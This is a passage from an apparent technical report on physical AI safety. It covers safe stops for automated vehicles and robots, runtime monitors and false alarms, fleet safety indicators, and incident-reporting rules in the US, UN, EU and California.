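The UN rules use the more modest term *mitigated risk condition*. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters were still replacing the older wording in one table of the global text in May 2026. The rules state when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. Under proposed guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights. The guidance gives stopping in lane, on the shoulder, after a motorway exit or in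 the nearest parking spot as examples, without ranking them. The experts recommended leaving out an explanation of how fallback would differ between two classes of driving feature, because they had not fully explored the question.

Manufacturers have to report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs one. In April 2026 SAE pointed out that the text does not require a report when the vehicle reaches that condition in an unsafe place, or when it conflicts with other traffic on the way there, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of SAE's rationale. The text also does not define an unsafe place. A car that stopped on a level crossing with its parking brake on would therefore count as having reached the condition. By contrast, California's new reports on immobilised vehicles must state whether the car stopped on rail tracks.

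International test methods are most complete for the simplest manoeuvres. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) classifies the manoeuvres that lead to a minimal risk condition, but gives test procedures only for the two simplest, a straight stop and a stop that follows the lane. Another part of the standard, on stopping at the shoulder, is still in draft.

### Getting moving again

A stopped car stays exposed until someone moves it. Kröger and Brettin, in a paper also titled *Automated vehicles*, list nearly thirty reasons a car might stop this way, from black ice to violent passengers, and find that regulations and standards contain very little on how the stop should end. They cite earlier research whose criteria for judging a minimal risk condition are how often it occurs, how dangerous the car's position is and how quickly someone resolves it.

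Suppose a fleet's cars stop in a live lane once every 20,000 miles and stay there for 20 minutes, and that other vehicles hit a stopped car once per 100 hours of stopped time. Over a million miles, there would be 50 stops totalling about 17 hours, and about 0.17 expected collisions. Sending help sooner, so that each stop lasted ten minutes, would halve the expected collisions, as would preventing half of the stops.

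The rules for restarting a vehicle after a safety stop, the counterpart of a manual reset, are less settled. EU rules allow a car to move again once its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop has gone. According to Kröger and Brettin, ISO 23793-1 always requires a human to be involved. In Germany a remote supervisor checks the manoeuvre the car proposes, while in Switzerland only a driver on the spot may move a car that cannot move itself. Partial failures are the hardest to judge. A car that has lost one of its two power supplies can still drive, but one more fault could leave it stranded somewhere worse.

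Kröger and Brettin doubt that a remote operator will reliably judge when a vehicle should leave its safe state. After a long uneventful spell, the operator has to understand an unfamiliar scene from incomplete data, perhaps with other vehicles waiting. Leaving too early can be worse than staying, as when a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it.

### Stops that cause harm

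For a car on rail tracks, almost any movement is better than stopping, because a train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 550 metres to stop. The designer can program the car to enter a crossing only when there is room for it on the far side, and to clear the tracks before stopping if it detects a fault while on them. The second rule requires a short stretch of fail-operational driving, which a car with a broken axle could not manage. The operator would then need a quick way to warn the railway.

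*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects other cases of harmful stops. In Austin in 2026, a driverless car stopped in the road near the scene of a shooting and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers steered it away. During severe weather there in 2024, several cars pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once and clogged the narrow streets. These cases come from news reports, hearings and court papers, so they show what kinds of failure occur but not how common each kind is.

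Tandon and colleagues want driverless cars to recognise officers' gestures and spoken instructions, supported by remote guidance. A car that could follow an officer's wave would clear an ambulance's path much faster than one waiting for a call centre. But the car would also have to tell an officer from an impostor in a yellow vest, and a mistake could send it into danger. California's less ambitious solution is a 2024 state law that requires a dedicated emergency telephone line and lets emergency officials move a driverless car or direct its movement.

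### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped at dark signals with their hazard lights flashing. Some had stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

The cars that stalled during the outage were waiting for confirmation checks and were not broken. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request a confirmation check first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo did not say how many cars stalled or how long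 they waited.

A queue of this kind can grow quickly. Suppose 20 people answer requests and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can handle 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, the wait is short. If a power cut raises the rate to 60, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after half an hour a new request waits 15 minutes. A safety argument that treated each car's request as an independent event would not account for this surge, because one substation fire caused all the requests.

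As the outage continued, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It later said it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment and was adapting them to the size of its fleet. It began giving all its cars information about regional outages so they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised better emergency procedures and updated training for first responders.

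The software change addresses the immediate cause, since cars that send fewer requests add less to the queue. It also removes some human checks at intersections that are more dangerous than usual, so Waymo needs evidence that the cars can cross them safely without confirmation. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence, but the company did not report how many of them a person had confirmed or how many involved a close call. Another event, such as an earthquake, could still cause a surge of requests for a different reason. Giving each car a time limit on waiting for a reply would be safer. When the limit expires, the car would clear the intersection by a cautious route or, better, park before reaching it.

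### Testing the safe state

In fault injection tests of a fallback, engineers should cause each fault when its consequences would be worst. A basic set of tests for the warehouse robot might look like this.

| Fault | When to cause it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of main power | At full speed with the heaviest load | The spring brakes stop the robot within its zone and keep it there; the arm does not drop |
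| Frozen AI computer | While driving, with the last speed command still active | The safety controller stops the robot |
| Loss of network | At a junction, while the robot waits for an instruction | The robot stops clear of the junction and of fire exits |
| Covered scanner window | While someone approaches | The robot stops and does not resume by itself |
| Return of power | After each of the other tests | Nothing moves until someone gives a start command |

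Designers can easily overlook that a technician may have a hand in the gripper when the power comes back, and the last test catches that mistake.

Engineers should also cause a second fault while the machine is still responding to the first. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium gives the example of a car that loses its main power supply, begins to pull over and then drains its reserve battery in slow traffic. The test should measure how long an old, cold reserve battery lasts. If it lasts 60 seconds and reaching the shoulder takes 90, the car needs a rule for abandoning the pull-over and stopping in its lane before the power runs out.

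Network tests have to include brief interruptions as well as long ones, because a car that stops at every dead spot will cause more danger than it avoids. After what happened in San Francisco, they should also cover the whole fleet. An operator can simulate a thousand cars sending help requests within ten minutes, with half the mobile masts down, and measure the longest wait. Sensor tests should include two sensors that give conflicting readings, since the easiest fault to detect is a sensor that stops sending data.

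Where a vehicle stops matters as much as the stop itself. Engineers can simulate a fault every ten metres along a 20-kilometre route, which takes 2,000 runs for each type of fault, and map where the vehicle stops each time. If any of those places are on rail tracks or in front of a fire station, the manufacturer can change the fallback or the route before any car carries passengers there. Engineers should then repeat a few of the runs on a test track, because the simulator may not accurately model how a car steers with a failed motor.

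Testers can let a humanoid fall onto mats in an empty room and use cameras to record how far each part lands from the feet. Drone makers can drop a weighted airframe to measure the height its parachute needs. For a surgical robot, testers should cut the power while the jaws hold artificial tissue, then time an ordinary theatre team as it frees the instrument. The manufacturer's own engineers would probably be faster, so timing them would underestimate the delay in a real operation, where they will not be present.

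## Monitoring behaviour and deciding when to intervene

A safe state protects people only if the machine starts moving towards it in time. Engineers cannot determine when that should happen from evidence gathered before release. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that neither testing nor proof can guarantee that a machine will meet only the situations its designers anticipated. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, which tracks the machine's behaviour as it works and can limit, override or stop it.

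### A trusted monitor and a trusted backup

The standard design is called *runtime assurance*, or the *Simplex architecture*, and *GURU* (2026) traces it to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simpler monitor checks the controller's output against limits, and when the machine is about to break one, a switch hands control to a verified backup. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update software while it was running. Both uses meant running software that nobody had yet shown to be safe, and most learned software has the same problem.

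The design moves the burden of proof from the complex controller to the monitor, the switch and the backup. In aviation, the standards body ASTM's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe during design. Under the standard, the protective components must meet whatever assurance level a safety assessment sets for them.

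The warehouse robot already works this way. Its route planner is the complex controller, the laser scanner and safety controller are the monitor and switch, and the brakes are the backup. A drone needs a more capable backup, because it has to keep flying.

### The last moment to hand over

The monitor has to hand control to the backup while the backup can still reach a safe state from the machine's current position. It must also allow for anything the complex controller might do before the next check.

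Suppose the warehouse robot is approaching a pallet at 1.0 m/s with worn brakes, and the monitor checks ten times a second. With a delay of 0.25 seconds and braking at 1.0 m/s², the robot needs 0.75 metres to stop. In the tenth of a second before the next check, the planner could speed the robot up to 1.1 m/s and cover 0.105 metres. Stopping would then take another 0.88 metres. The monitor must therefore hand control to the backup when the clear distance falls to 0.985 metres, even though the robot could still stop in 0.75. A stronger backup would let the planner keep control closer to the pallet. With new brakes, which slow the robot at 1.6 m/s², the monitor could wait until 0.76 metres.

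For a more complicated machine, the monitor predicts the path that the backup would follow and finds the smallest margin to any limit along it. The path must also end in a state that the backup can hold. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, applied this condition to a modified F-16 fighter jet, with a level 180-degree turn as the backup. Their software blends the two commands instead of switching abruptly:

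command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command, with *λ* = *e*^(−*βh*)

Here *h* is the smallest margin and *β* sets how early the backup begins to take over. Far from every limit, *λ* is close to zero, so the pilot flies normally. At a limit, *h* is zero and *λ* is 1, so the backup has full control.

In September 2024 the jet completed 14 test points over five flights while a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force. The altitude and airspace limits held every time. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the software capped only the commanded g-force and the aircraft followed commands less closely than its simplified model did. Near the altitude limits, the jet bobbed up and down as the pilot and the backup pushed in opposite directions.

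Fourteen successes alone would rule out only a failure rate above about 19%, so most of the assurance comes from the mathematical proof, which applies to the simplified model. Singletary also heads a company that develops such software. The monitor's task was easier in one important respect than those of most physical AI, because an aircraft's instruments measure altitude and position directly and the monitor never had to recognise a person.

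### What a monitor can watch

A safety function needs a signal with a known and low failure rate, which excludes several signals that look attractive at first.

| Signal | Example in the warehouse | Dependable enough for a safety function? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Speed, clear distance, contact force | Yes, with safety-rated sensors |
| Leaving the ODD | The robot crosses a boundary, or the floor is wet | Yes if a sensor measures the condition directly; no if a learned model has to recognise it |
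| Sensor health | A blocked scanner window, a frozen image | Yes for faults with a known signature; gradual degradation is harder to detect |
| Unfamiliar input | An image unlike the training data | No |
| Model uncertainty | A low confidence score | No |
| Disagreement between channels | The scanner measures an object where the vision model reports clear floor | Yes, if the channels work differently and a stop is safe whichever is right |

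How unfamiliar something looks to a vision model is often a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A forklift decorated for Christmas may look unfamiliar but be easy to avoid, while a picker in a reflective rain cape may look like an ordinary shrink-wrapped pallet. Confidence scores can also be misleading. Research cited by Or shows that neural networks can be overconfident, especially in conditions that differ from their training data.

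These signals also change with the task. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that predicts failure from a robot model's internal activity. They set its threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but the rate averaged 26.5% on held-out runs. A developer can still use such a signal to slow the robot or save a recording for review, as long as the protective stop does not depend on it.

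### Gaps between the model and the motors

Even a dependable monitor usually relies on the machine's picture of the world being correct. Or's review, dated May 2026, examines this assumption across eleven bodies of research, including robot models, simulators, control theory, runtime assurance, uncertainty estimation and attempts to talk robots into harmful acts. It focuses on the moment after a model proposes an action and before the hardware carries it out.

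Under Or's formal definition, a silent failure occurs when the system authorises an action that the true situation does not permit, or authorises one without sufficient evidence. A robot that relies on an outdated map to enter an aisle has therefore failed silently even if the aisle is empty. The definition is useful because a count of collisions would miss such cases. The causes he lists include drifting sensors, hidden areas and "hallucinated affordances", in which a model wrongly treats an object or surface as usable. For example, a robot might try to lift a box by a loose flap.

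According to Or, none of the eleven bodies of research provides a complete check. Filters from control theory can keep a machine within its limits, but they need its correct position and a good model of its motion. Filters on instructions can block harmful orders. One such system, RoboGuard, cut the share of unsafe plans executed from 92% to below 2.5% in its own tests, but Or notes that a robot would still need checks on its sensors and on whether the action is physically possible. Detectors of unfamiliar input flag it but don't determine what the machine should do next.

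Or proposes recording every proposed action with the evidence, the active limits, the decision and its timing. Evaluators could then measure how many invalid actions the system stops before they begin, and how many valid ones it blocks. If it intervenes in 95 of 100 invalid actions but 15 of those interventions come too late, its useful rate is 80%.

The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy, which Or has not tested. Zhu and Cai reviewed a wider range of AI agents and likewise found that evidence of authorisation, recovery and independent verification has not kept pace with the agents' capabilities. A practical difficulty is that judging whether the machine's picture of the world is reliable may require another learned model, which someone would then have to assure.

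### When the monitor and the controller fail together

If the monitor and the controller rely on the same sensor, one disturbance can defeat both. An American investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, illustrates this. FSD relies entirely on cameras to sense the road. One of its functions is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the cameras, and then warn the driver.

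NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (March 2026) listed nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. This pattern is consistent with a shared cause, since glare that hides a car can also hide the evidence that the system is missing something.

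NHTSA has not concluded that relying on cameras is a defect. Tesla's analysis found that an update to the warning function might have affected three of the nine crashes. The investigation now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how much time passes between the first obscured view, its detection and the driver's alert. NHTSA also requested everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", but the letter does not include the document's conclusions.

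The usual answer is diverse channels, which measure the same thing by different physical principles. Radar copes well with glare and dust but gives a coarse outline, while a laser scanner works in the dark but may fail in thick fog. Diversity matters for software too. *GURU* notes that in nuclear plants the main concern is faults common to every identical copy of a program, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

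Shared causes weaken a vote among channels just as they weaken a pair of similar neural networks. If three channels each miss 1% of people and the robot stops when at least two detect someone, it fails to stop for about 0.03% of people when the errors are independent, but about 0.12% when a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause common to all three. The developer therefore has to look for less obvious connections between channels. The warehouse robot's scanner and camera use different principles, but if they share a bracket, one knock from a pallet could misalign both.

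If either of two channels can stop the robot by itself, the robot is more likely to detect a person, but it also stops for false alarms from both channels.

### Why most stops can be false

Suppose a dangerous event occurs once in 10,000 operating hours, and a monitor catches 99% of such events but raises one false alarm every 100 hours. Over 10,000 hours it makes 0.99 justified stops on average and 100 false ones:

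0.99/(0.99 + 100) ≈ 0.98%

Only about one stop in a hundred is justified. Catching every event would barely change this, but cutting false alarms to one per 10,000 hours would make about half the stops justified.

A monitor can be worthwhile even if only a low percentage of its stops prevent a dangerous event. If each false stop delays the warehouse robot by 20 seconds, the company loses about 33 minutes for each dangerous event prevented, which is a small loss if the event would have crushed someone's chest. But a car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind. If more than about one false stop in a hundred caused a crash as bad as the one the monitor was meant to prevent, the monitor would do more harm than good.

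Staff also get used to false alarms. The fifty warehouse robots run 365,000 hours a year, so they would make about 36 justified stops and 3,650 false ones, or ten false stops a day. At that rate, a worker may reasonably assume that the next stop is false too.

One false alarm per 100 hours is also far better than some experimental monitors achieve. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested monitors on four driving planners. At one false alarm every two minutes, a leading monitor caught only 34% to 54% of the episodes in which a planned path led to a collision. It caught 71% to 84% at one false alarm every 30 seconds. These episodes occurred every 26 to 45 seconds, so the planners were much more accident-prone than a working robotaxi.

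Engineers can remove many false alarms by requiring the signal to persist before the system responds. In *LSRE* (2025), this kind of filter cut false alarms from 8.29% of camera frames to 0.98% during 30 minutes of simulated normal driving. But the machine keeps moving during the delay and has less room to stop, as happened when the warehouse technician made the scanner confirm each object over several extra scans.

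### Slowing before stopping

A graded response starts with something less disruptive than a full stop. Suppose the warehouse robot reacts to a weak warning by slowing from 1.2 to 0.4 m/s for three seconds, and stops only if the warning persists. Each slowdown adds two seconds of travel time, and each stop adds 20. If nine out of ten false alarms clear during the slowdown, 100 false alarms cause a total delay of 100 × 2 + 10 × 20 = 400 seconds instead of 2,000. The share of justified stops rises from 1% to about 9%, provided that real warnings persist.

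The robot may take those three seconds only if its backup could still stop it in time afterwards. Taking that time is suitable for early, uncertain signals, such as an unfamiliar image, but the robot must stop immediately if a person is inside the protective zone.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues put a price on false alarms in simulated tasks with a robot arm. They restored the simulator to saved moments in each run and compared what happened if the robot carried on, tried a short recovery routine or gave up and started again. Acting on alarms pays only if the false-alarm rate stays below

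*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *s*/*c*

where *p* is the share of runs that fail, *s* the average saving per failed run and *c* the cost of interrupting a good run. They measured costs in resets, with one reset as the unit. For one robot model and a simple monitor, *p* was 13.7%, *s* about 0.079 and *c* about 1.24, which gives a limit of 1.0%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%. Even an ideal monitor that recognised every failure immediately could afford only 2.0% to 3.3%.

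When an alarm triggered a milder recovery routine, in which the arm paused, sometimes released its object, and drew back, the extra cost was 3.1 to 13.4 times lower than with a full reset. The routine also gave the robot a reasonable chance of finishing in 33 of 66 failed runs, compared with 14 if it carried on. Still, none of the monitors clearly did better than ignoring the alarms in the main tests. These costs count only time and resets, and every failure was a robot running out of time. If some failures had injured people, *s* would be much larger, and the monitor could raise many more false alarms and still be worth using.

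### Indicators for a whole fleet

A monitor on one robot reacts within a fraction of a second but cannot detect that the whole fleet is getting slightly worse. Safety performance indicators, the measurements attached to claims in the safety case, can show this wider decline. As Herd and Heinemann explain, UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, from leading indicators, which give earlier warning. If the warehouse fleet has one contact with a person every 100 days, managers might need a year or more to notice, by counting contacts alone, that the rate had doubled.

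A leading indicator reveals problems much sooner. The warehouse robot's safety case includes the claim that its vision model detects people in at least 999 passes out of 1,000, which allows about ten misses a day across the fleet. Staff can identify these misses from the scanner's abrupt stops, after checking the recordings to exclude stops caused by pallets or dust.

The developer sets the threshold at 20 such stops a day. If the model only just meets its claimed miss rate, the count will exceed 20 by chance about once in 630 days. If the miss rate doubles, the count will exceed 20 on about 44% of days, so the developer will probably notice the problem within a few days.

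One Tuesday the count of stops reaches 27. The recordings show that 19 of them involved people in reflective capes, which the company had handed out on Monday. The engineers trace the problem to the claim that the training and test images represent the clothing worn in this warehouse. That claim is now false, so it no longer supports the 999-in-1,000 claim. The company can take the capes back that afternoon, while the developer collects new images and repeats the tests. Nobody has been hurt, because the scanner stopped the robots each time.

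An unusually good figure also deserves attention. If the fleet normally averages ten such stops a day, a day with none would occur by chance only about once in 22,000 days, so a broken log is a more likely explanation. Herd and Heinemann describe a proposal by Ratiu and colleagues to add "meta-SPIs", which check whether the indicators can be trusted.

Regulators have not settled how much weight to give such early signs. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a proposed change to the UN guidance on reporting unreasonable risks would delete references to reduced safety margins and to exceeding overall thresholds for hazard exposure. Manufacturers would still have to consider degradation beyond the expected variation, but they would have less guidance on recognising a problem before anyone is hurt.

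## Recording and reporting incidents

When a machine hits someone, the company may have only minutes to save the evidence and a few days to tell the authorities, probably before anyone knows the cause. Its staff therefore need a procedure they have practised.

Suppose a picker steps out from behind a rack, 0.9 metres ahead of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s with worn brakes. The scanner triggers a stop, but the robot is still moving at about 0.5 m/s when it hits and bruises her shin.

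The shift manager's first job is to preserve the data. If the robot stores only the last ten minutes of camera images, sending it back to work immediately would overwrite the images of the incident. Someone takes it out of service and copies the images, scanner log, speed record, map and software versions. They also compute a digital fingerprint of each file, which would reveal any later change.

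The safety manager then *classifies* the event by how badly it hurt the picker, how badly it could have hurt her, and which laws require a report. Nobody has to decide yet who was at fault. The company must *notify* the authorities before it finishes investigating, because most deadlines are counted from the day it learns of the event. The first report should therefore separate what staff know from what they don't. An incomplete account can seriously mislead a regulator, as Cruise's did after its car dragged a pedestrian.

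The *investigation* finds that the robot should have slowed to 0.4 m/s at that blind corner. Warehouse staff had created the corner two weeks earlier by moving a rack, and nobody had added the corner to the robots' list. As a *correction*, the operator slows every robot in the area and checks all the other corners. The developer then *revises the safety case*, which had relied on the list being up to date. It now needs evidence that staff update the list whenever they move a rack.

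The draft global rules for driverless vehicles require much the same sequence of steps. According to Sidley, manufacturers need processes to monitor their vehicles, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what they learn to refine their list of hazards.

### What a driverless vehicle has to record

The UN rules require a *data storage system for automated driving*, or DSSAD, which TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* compares to an aircraft's black box. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the system must log time-stamped events, such as someone switching automated driving on or off, the vehicle leaving its ODD, or a fallback response. Around a trigger such as a collision, it must also record continuous data on the vehicle's motion and its sensors. An April 2026 correction, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, made camera images mandatory from seven seconds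 before the trigger to seven seconds after. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 97 metres in seven seconds, so the images should often show when a pedestrian first came into view.

The event log can show whether the software or a person was driving. The ordinary event data recorders already in most new cars are much less informative. The EU rules for these recorders, published on EUR-Lex, leave out the location, the date and time, and any information about the driver. American regulators decided in 2024 to lengthen the recording before a crash from 5 seconds to 20, but NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) delayed the change.

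Investigators must also be able to trust and read the data. Sidley says the draft global text requires protection against manipulation, standard formats and an explanation from the manufacturer of what the data mean. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, anyone with a right to the data should be able to retrieve them through an interface that follows a publicly available standard. Otherwise, the police might need a manufacturer's help to read evidence against that manufacturer.

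A near miss may leave only a few entries in the event log, because nothing triggers the continuous recording. Even after a collision, the recorder might show that the car braked 0.4 seconds before impact but not why it braked so late. To find out whether the learned model failed to detect the pedestrian or predicted her path incorrectly, the developer needs the model's output and the exact software version. Developers should therefore store more than the rules require.

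### Triggers, deadlines and readers

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Standing General Order, serious crashes | A death, a hospital trip, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Five calendar days | NHTSA, which publishes redacted data monthly |
| US Standing General Order, lesser crashes | Damage above $1,000, or less if the car crashed alone or hit something | 15th of the next month | The same |
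| UN rules | Critical occurrences, other significant events and longer trends | Prompt notification, a short-term report and periodic reports | The authorities |
| California | Crashes, immobilisations, system failures, miles and, in testing, hard braking | Operating data monthly or quarterly | The California DMV |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, among others | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most widespread harm | National market surveillance authorities |
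| Medical devices, US | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it recurs | Usually 30 days for manufacturers | The Food and Drug Administration, which publishes most reports |
| Medical devices, EU | A serious incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a serious public health threat | National authorities |

In the United States, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, applies only to companies that NHTSA has named. There were 106 of them in May 2026. These companies must report an alleged crash even if they have not verified the facts, and a news story or a customer's complaint is enough to start the reporting period. A company that reports late or untruthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

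Companies must report a crash if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. In 2021 a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The California Assembly Transportation Committee explains that a diagnostic function had wrongly treated a harmless rounding error as a location error and switched the system off. A rule that covered only crashes with the system on at impact would have excluded this one, although the software caused it.

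The 2025 version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order dropped the one-day deadline for the worst crashes and the monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. It also exempts some minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the driverless one. If a robotaxi brakes unnecessarily and the car behind taps its bumper, causing $600 of damage and no injury, the company does not have to report it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) acknowledges that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary, but says reports of such minor crashes are less useful. In that May 2026 notice, the agency asked for approval to collect the reports for three more years and left the order unchanged. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

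The UN system covers more than crashes. According to Consumer Reports, it includes quick notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on trends. Quick notification lets an authority act before another vehicle fails in the same way, while periodic reports can reveal a decline that no single event would show. Failing to reach a safe stop is reportable, but stopping in an unsafe place is not. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the European Commission proposed in October 2026 that manufacturers also have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. Such a plan would be useful in an event like the San Francisco power cut.

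The AI Act's reporting duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems. For AI in regulated products, it applies in practice from 2 August 2028, when the Act's postponed duties begin. Makers of surgical robots will still report injuries under medical device law, because for medical devices the Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. The warehouse robot with a conventional scanner is not high-risk, so the picker's bruise would not trigger the Act's duty. A robot that relied on its vision model to stop would trigger it only if the robot caused serious harm.

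### What California measures now

Since April 2026, California has required every permit holder to report crashes in the federal format. Permit holders would have to keep reporting even if the federal government scrapped its own programme. The state also collects four kinds of operating data.

- **Immobilisations.** A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely. The report gives the road's speed limit, the minutes stopped and the attempts to move the car. It also states whether the car blocked emergency workers and whether others from the same company stopped at the same time.
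- **System failures.** A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the automated system from driving reliably.
- **Miles travelled.** The company reports the total.
- **Hard braking.** In autonomous mode, on a public road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher, the car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds and loses at least 3 m/s of speed. The report gives the location, the type of object that the car reacted to, and the loss of speed. Only vehicles on testing permits have to report this.

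Together, the braking thresholds exclude a brief dab on the brakes. Braking at 5 m/s² for half a second slows a car by only 2.5 m/s, so it has to brake at 6 m/s² or for about 0.6 seconds to slow by the required 3 m/s. The measure could give early warning of rear-end crashes, which made up 58% of the crashes of automated vehicles reported to the state from 2018 to 2022, according to a study the committee cites. It would be more useful if it also covered commercial robotaxis, which drive most of the miles.

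The committee says the DMV had learned of earlier immobilisations only from social media and the news. The new definition still has a gap. Suppose a car waits for a remote confirmation check, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut, and blocks an intersection for 15 minutes before driving off by itself. It would apparently not count as immobilised, because nobody retrieved or drove it.

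### The end of disengagement reports

Until 2026, companies testing autonomous vehicles in California had to report every *disengagement*, meaning a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology failed or safety required it. Journalists often ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

The ranking rewarded companies for discouraging precautionary takeovers. Suppose a company's drivers take over 100 times in 100,000 miles, and 90 of those takeovers are precautions. If managers tell the drivers to wait longer, the count might fall to 30, which would more than triple the company's miles per disengagement without any change to the software. The public would be in more danger, because drivers would have less time to correct a real mistake.

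The California DMV says it removed the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" and included routine interventions. Commenters had proposed counting system failures instead. That would exclude routine interventions, but the company would decide which takeovers count as failures. If a driver brakes because the car has not recognised a cyclist, the company might argue that nothing had malfunctioned. Functional insufficiencies, the typical weakness of learned software, could then go uncounted. The DMV could check this by asking for recordings of a random sample of the takeovers that the company left out.

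### Why a crash count misleads

Three invented companies show how far a count can stray from the truth.

| Company | Crashes reported | Miles driven | Reported crashes per million miles | Share of its crashes it hears about | True crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 million | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| B | 10 | 1 million | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| C | 12 | 4 million | 3 | 40% | 7.5 |

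B reports the fewest crashes but has the highest crash rate. Dividing reported crashes by miles driven corrects for differences in mileage, but it makes C look safest because C never learns of 60% of its crashes. If C fitted better data links, its reports would rise from 12 to 30 without any change in how its cars drive. A regulator that punished C for the increase would give other companies a reason not to fit better links.

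NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that crash reporting is uneven and that mileage data are missing. A manufacturer with advanced data links may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. This mainly affects driver assistance in privately owned cars, since a robotaxi operator normally finds out quickly when one of its cars crashes. Missing mileage affects both driver assistance and robotaxis. The California committee lists 1,352 crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas since 2021. These figures largely reflect where the cars operate, so they are of little use for judging which state is most dangerous.

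Consumer Reports wants companies to report the miles driven with the automated system on, and whether a crash involved a system failure, a fallback or remote assistance. NHTSA has refused to add mileage. It says its crash-reporting order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies fairly, and that it can request mileage during an investigation. NHTSA can justify investigating a single alarming crash without mileage, but it also needs to notice when a fleet's crash rate doubles, and without mileage it can't tell whether a rising crash count reflects a higher rate or a growing fleet. Reporting mileage would add little work for robotaxi companies, which already count their miles for California.

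### Robots have no comparable register

Nobody publishes a register of robot incidents comparable to NHTSA's crash data, so researchers rely mostly on workplace injury records. American employers must report a death to the federal workplace safety agency within eight hours, and an amputation, the loss of an eye or a hospital admission within 24 hours. These reports describe the injury and the employer, but not the robot's software version or how many hours the fleet had run.

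Finding the robot cases is laborious. For a 2023 study, Larry Layne searched an American census of workplace deaths for robot keywords and found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk from mobile machines with learned software. It also can't be converted into a death rate without the robots' operating hours, which are missing.

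Less serious events mostly go unrecorded. An American employer would not have to log the picker's bruise if it needed only first aid, and a humanoid that lost control and broke equipment would leave no injury record. Injury records for employees also omit visitors. Dangerous home robots can be reported through general channels for consumer products, but these do not collect the information an assessor would need to compare robots.

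A useful register could start with contacts between robots and people, falls by humanoids and failed protective stops. Each entry could include the robot's model, software version, type of site and operating hours. Fleet operators could supply most of this from existing logs. Small firms might find it harder, and customers might not want their suppliers to publish accidents that happened in the customers' warehouses. The register could leave out customers' names without losing much of its value for safety.

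### Burden and trade secrets against public access

NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours, shared among an engineer, two managers and a lawyer. With about 9,574 reports and updates a year, the total is 19,208 hours, down from 31,319 under the previous version. That averages about 175 hours for each of 110 companies, or roughly a month's work for one person. Some commenters disputed the estimate, and a complicated crash surely takes longer than two hours to report. Still, the burden looks modest for a company that runs vehicles on public roads.

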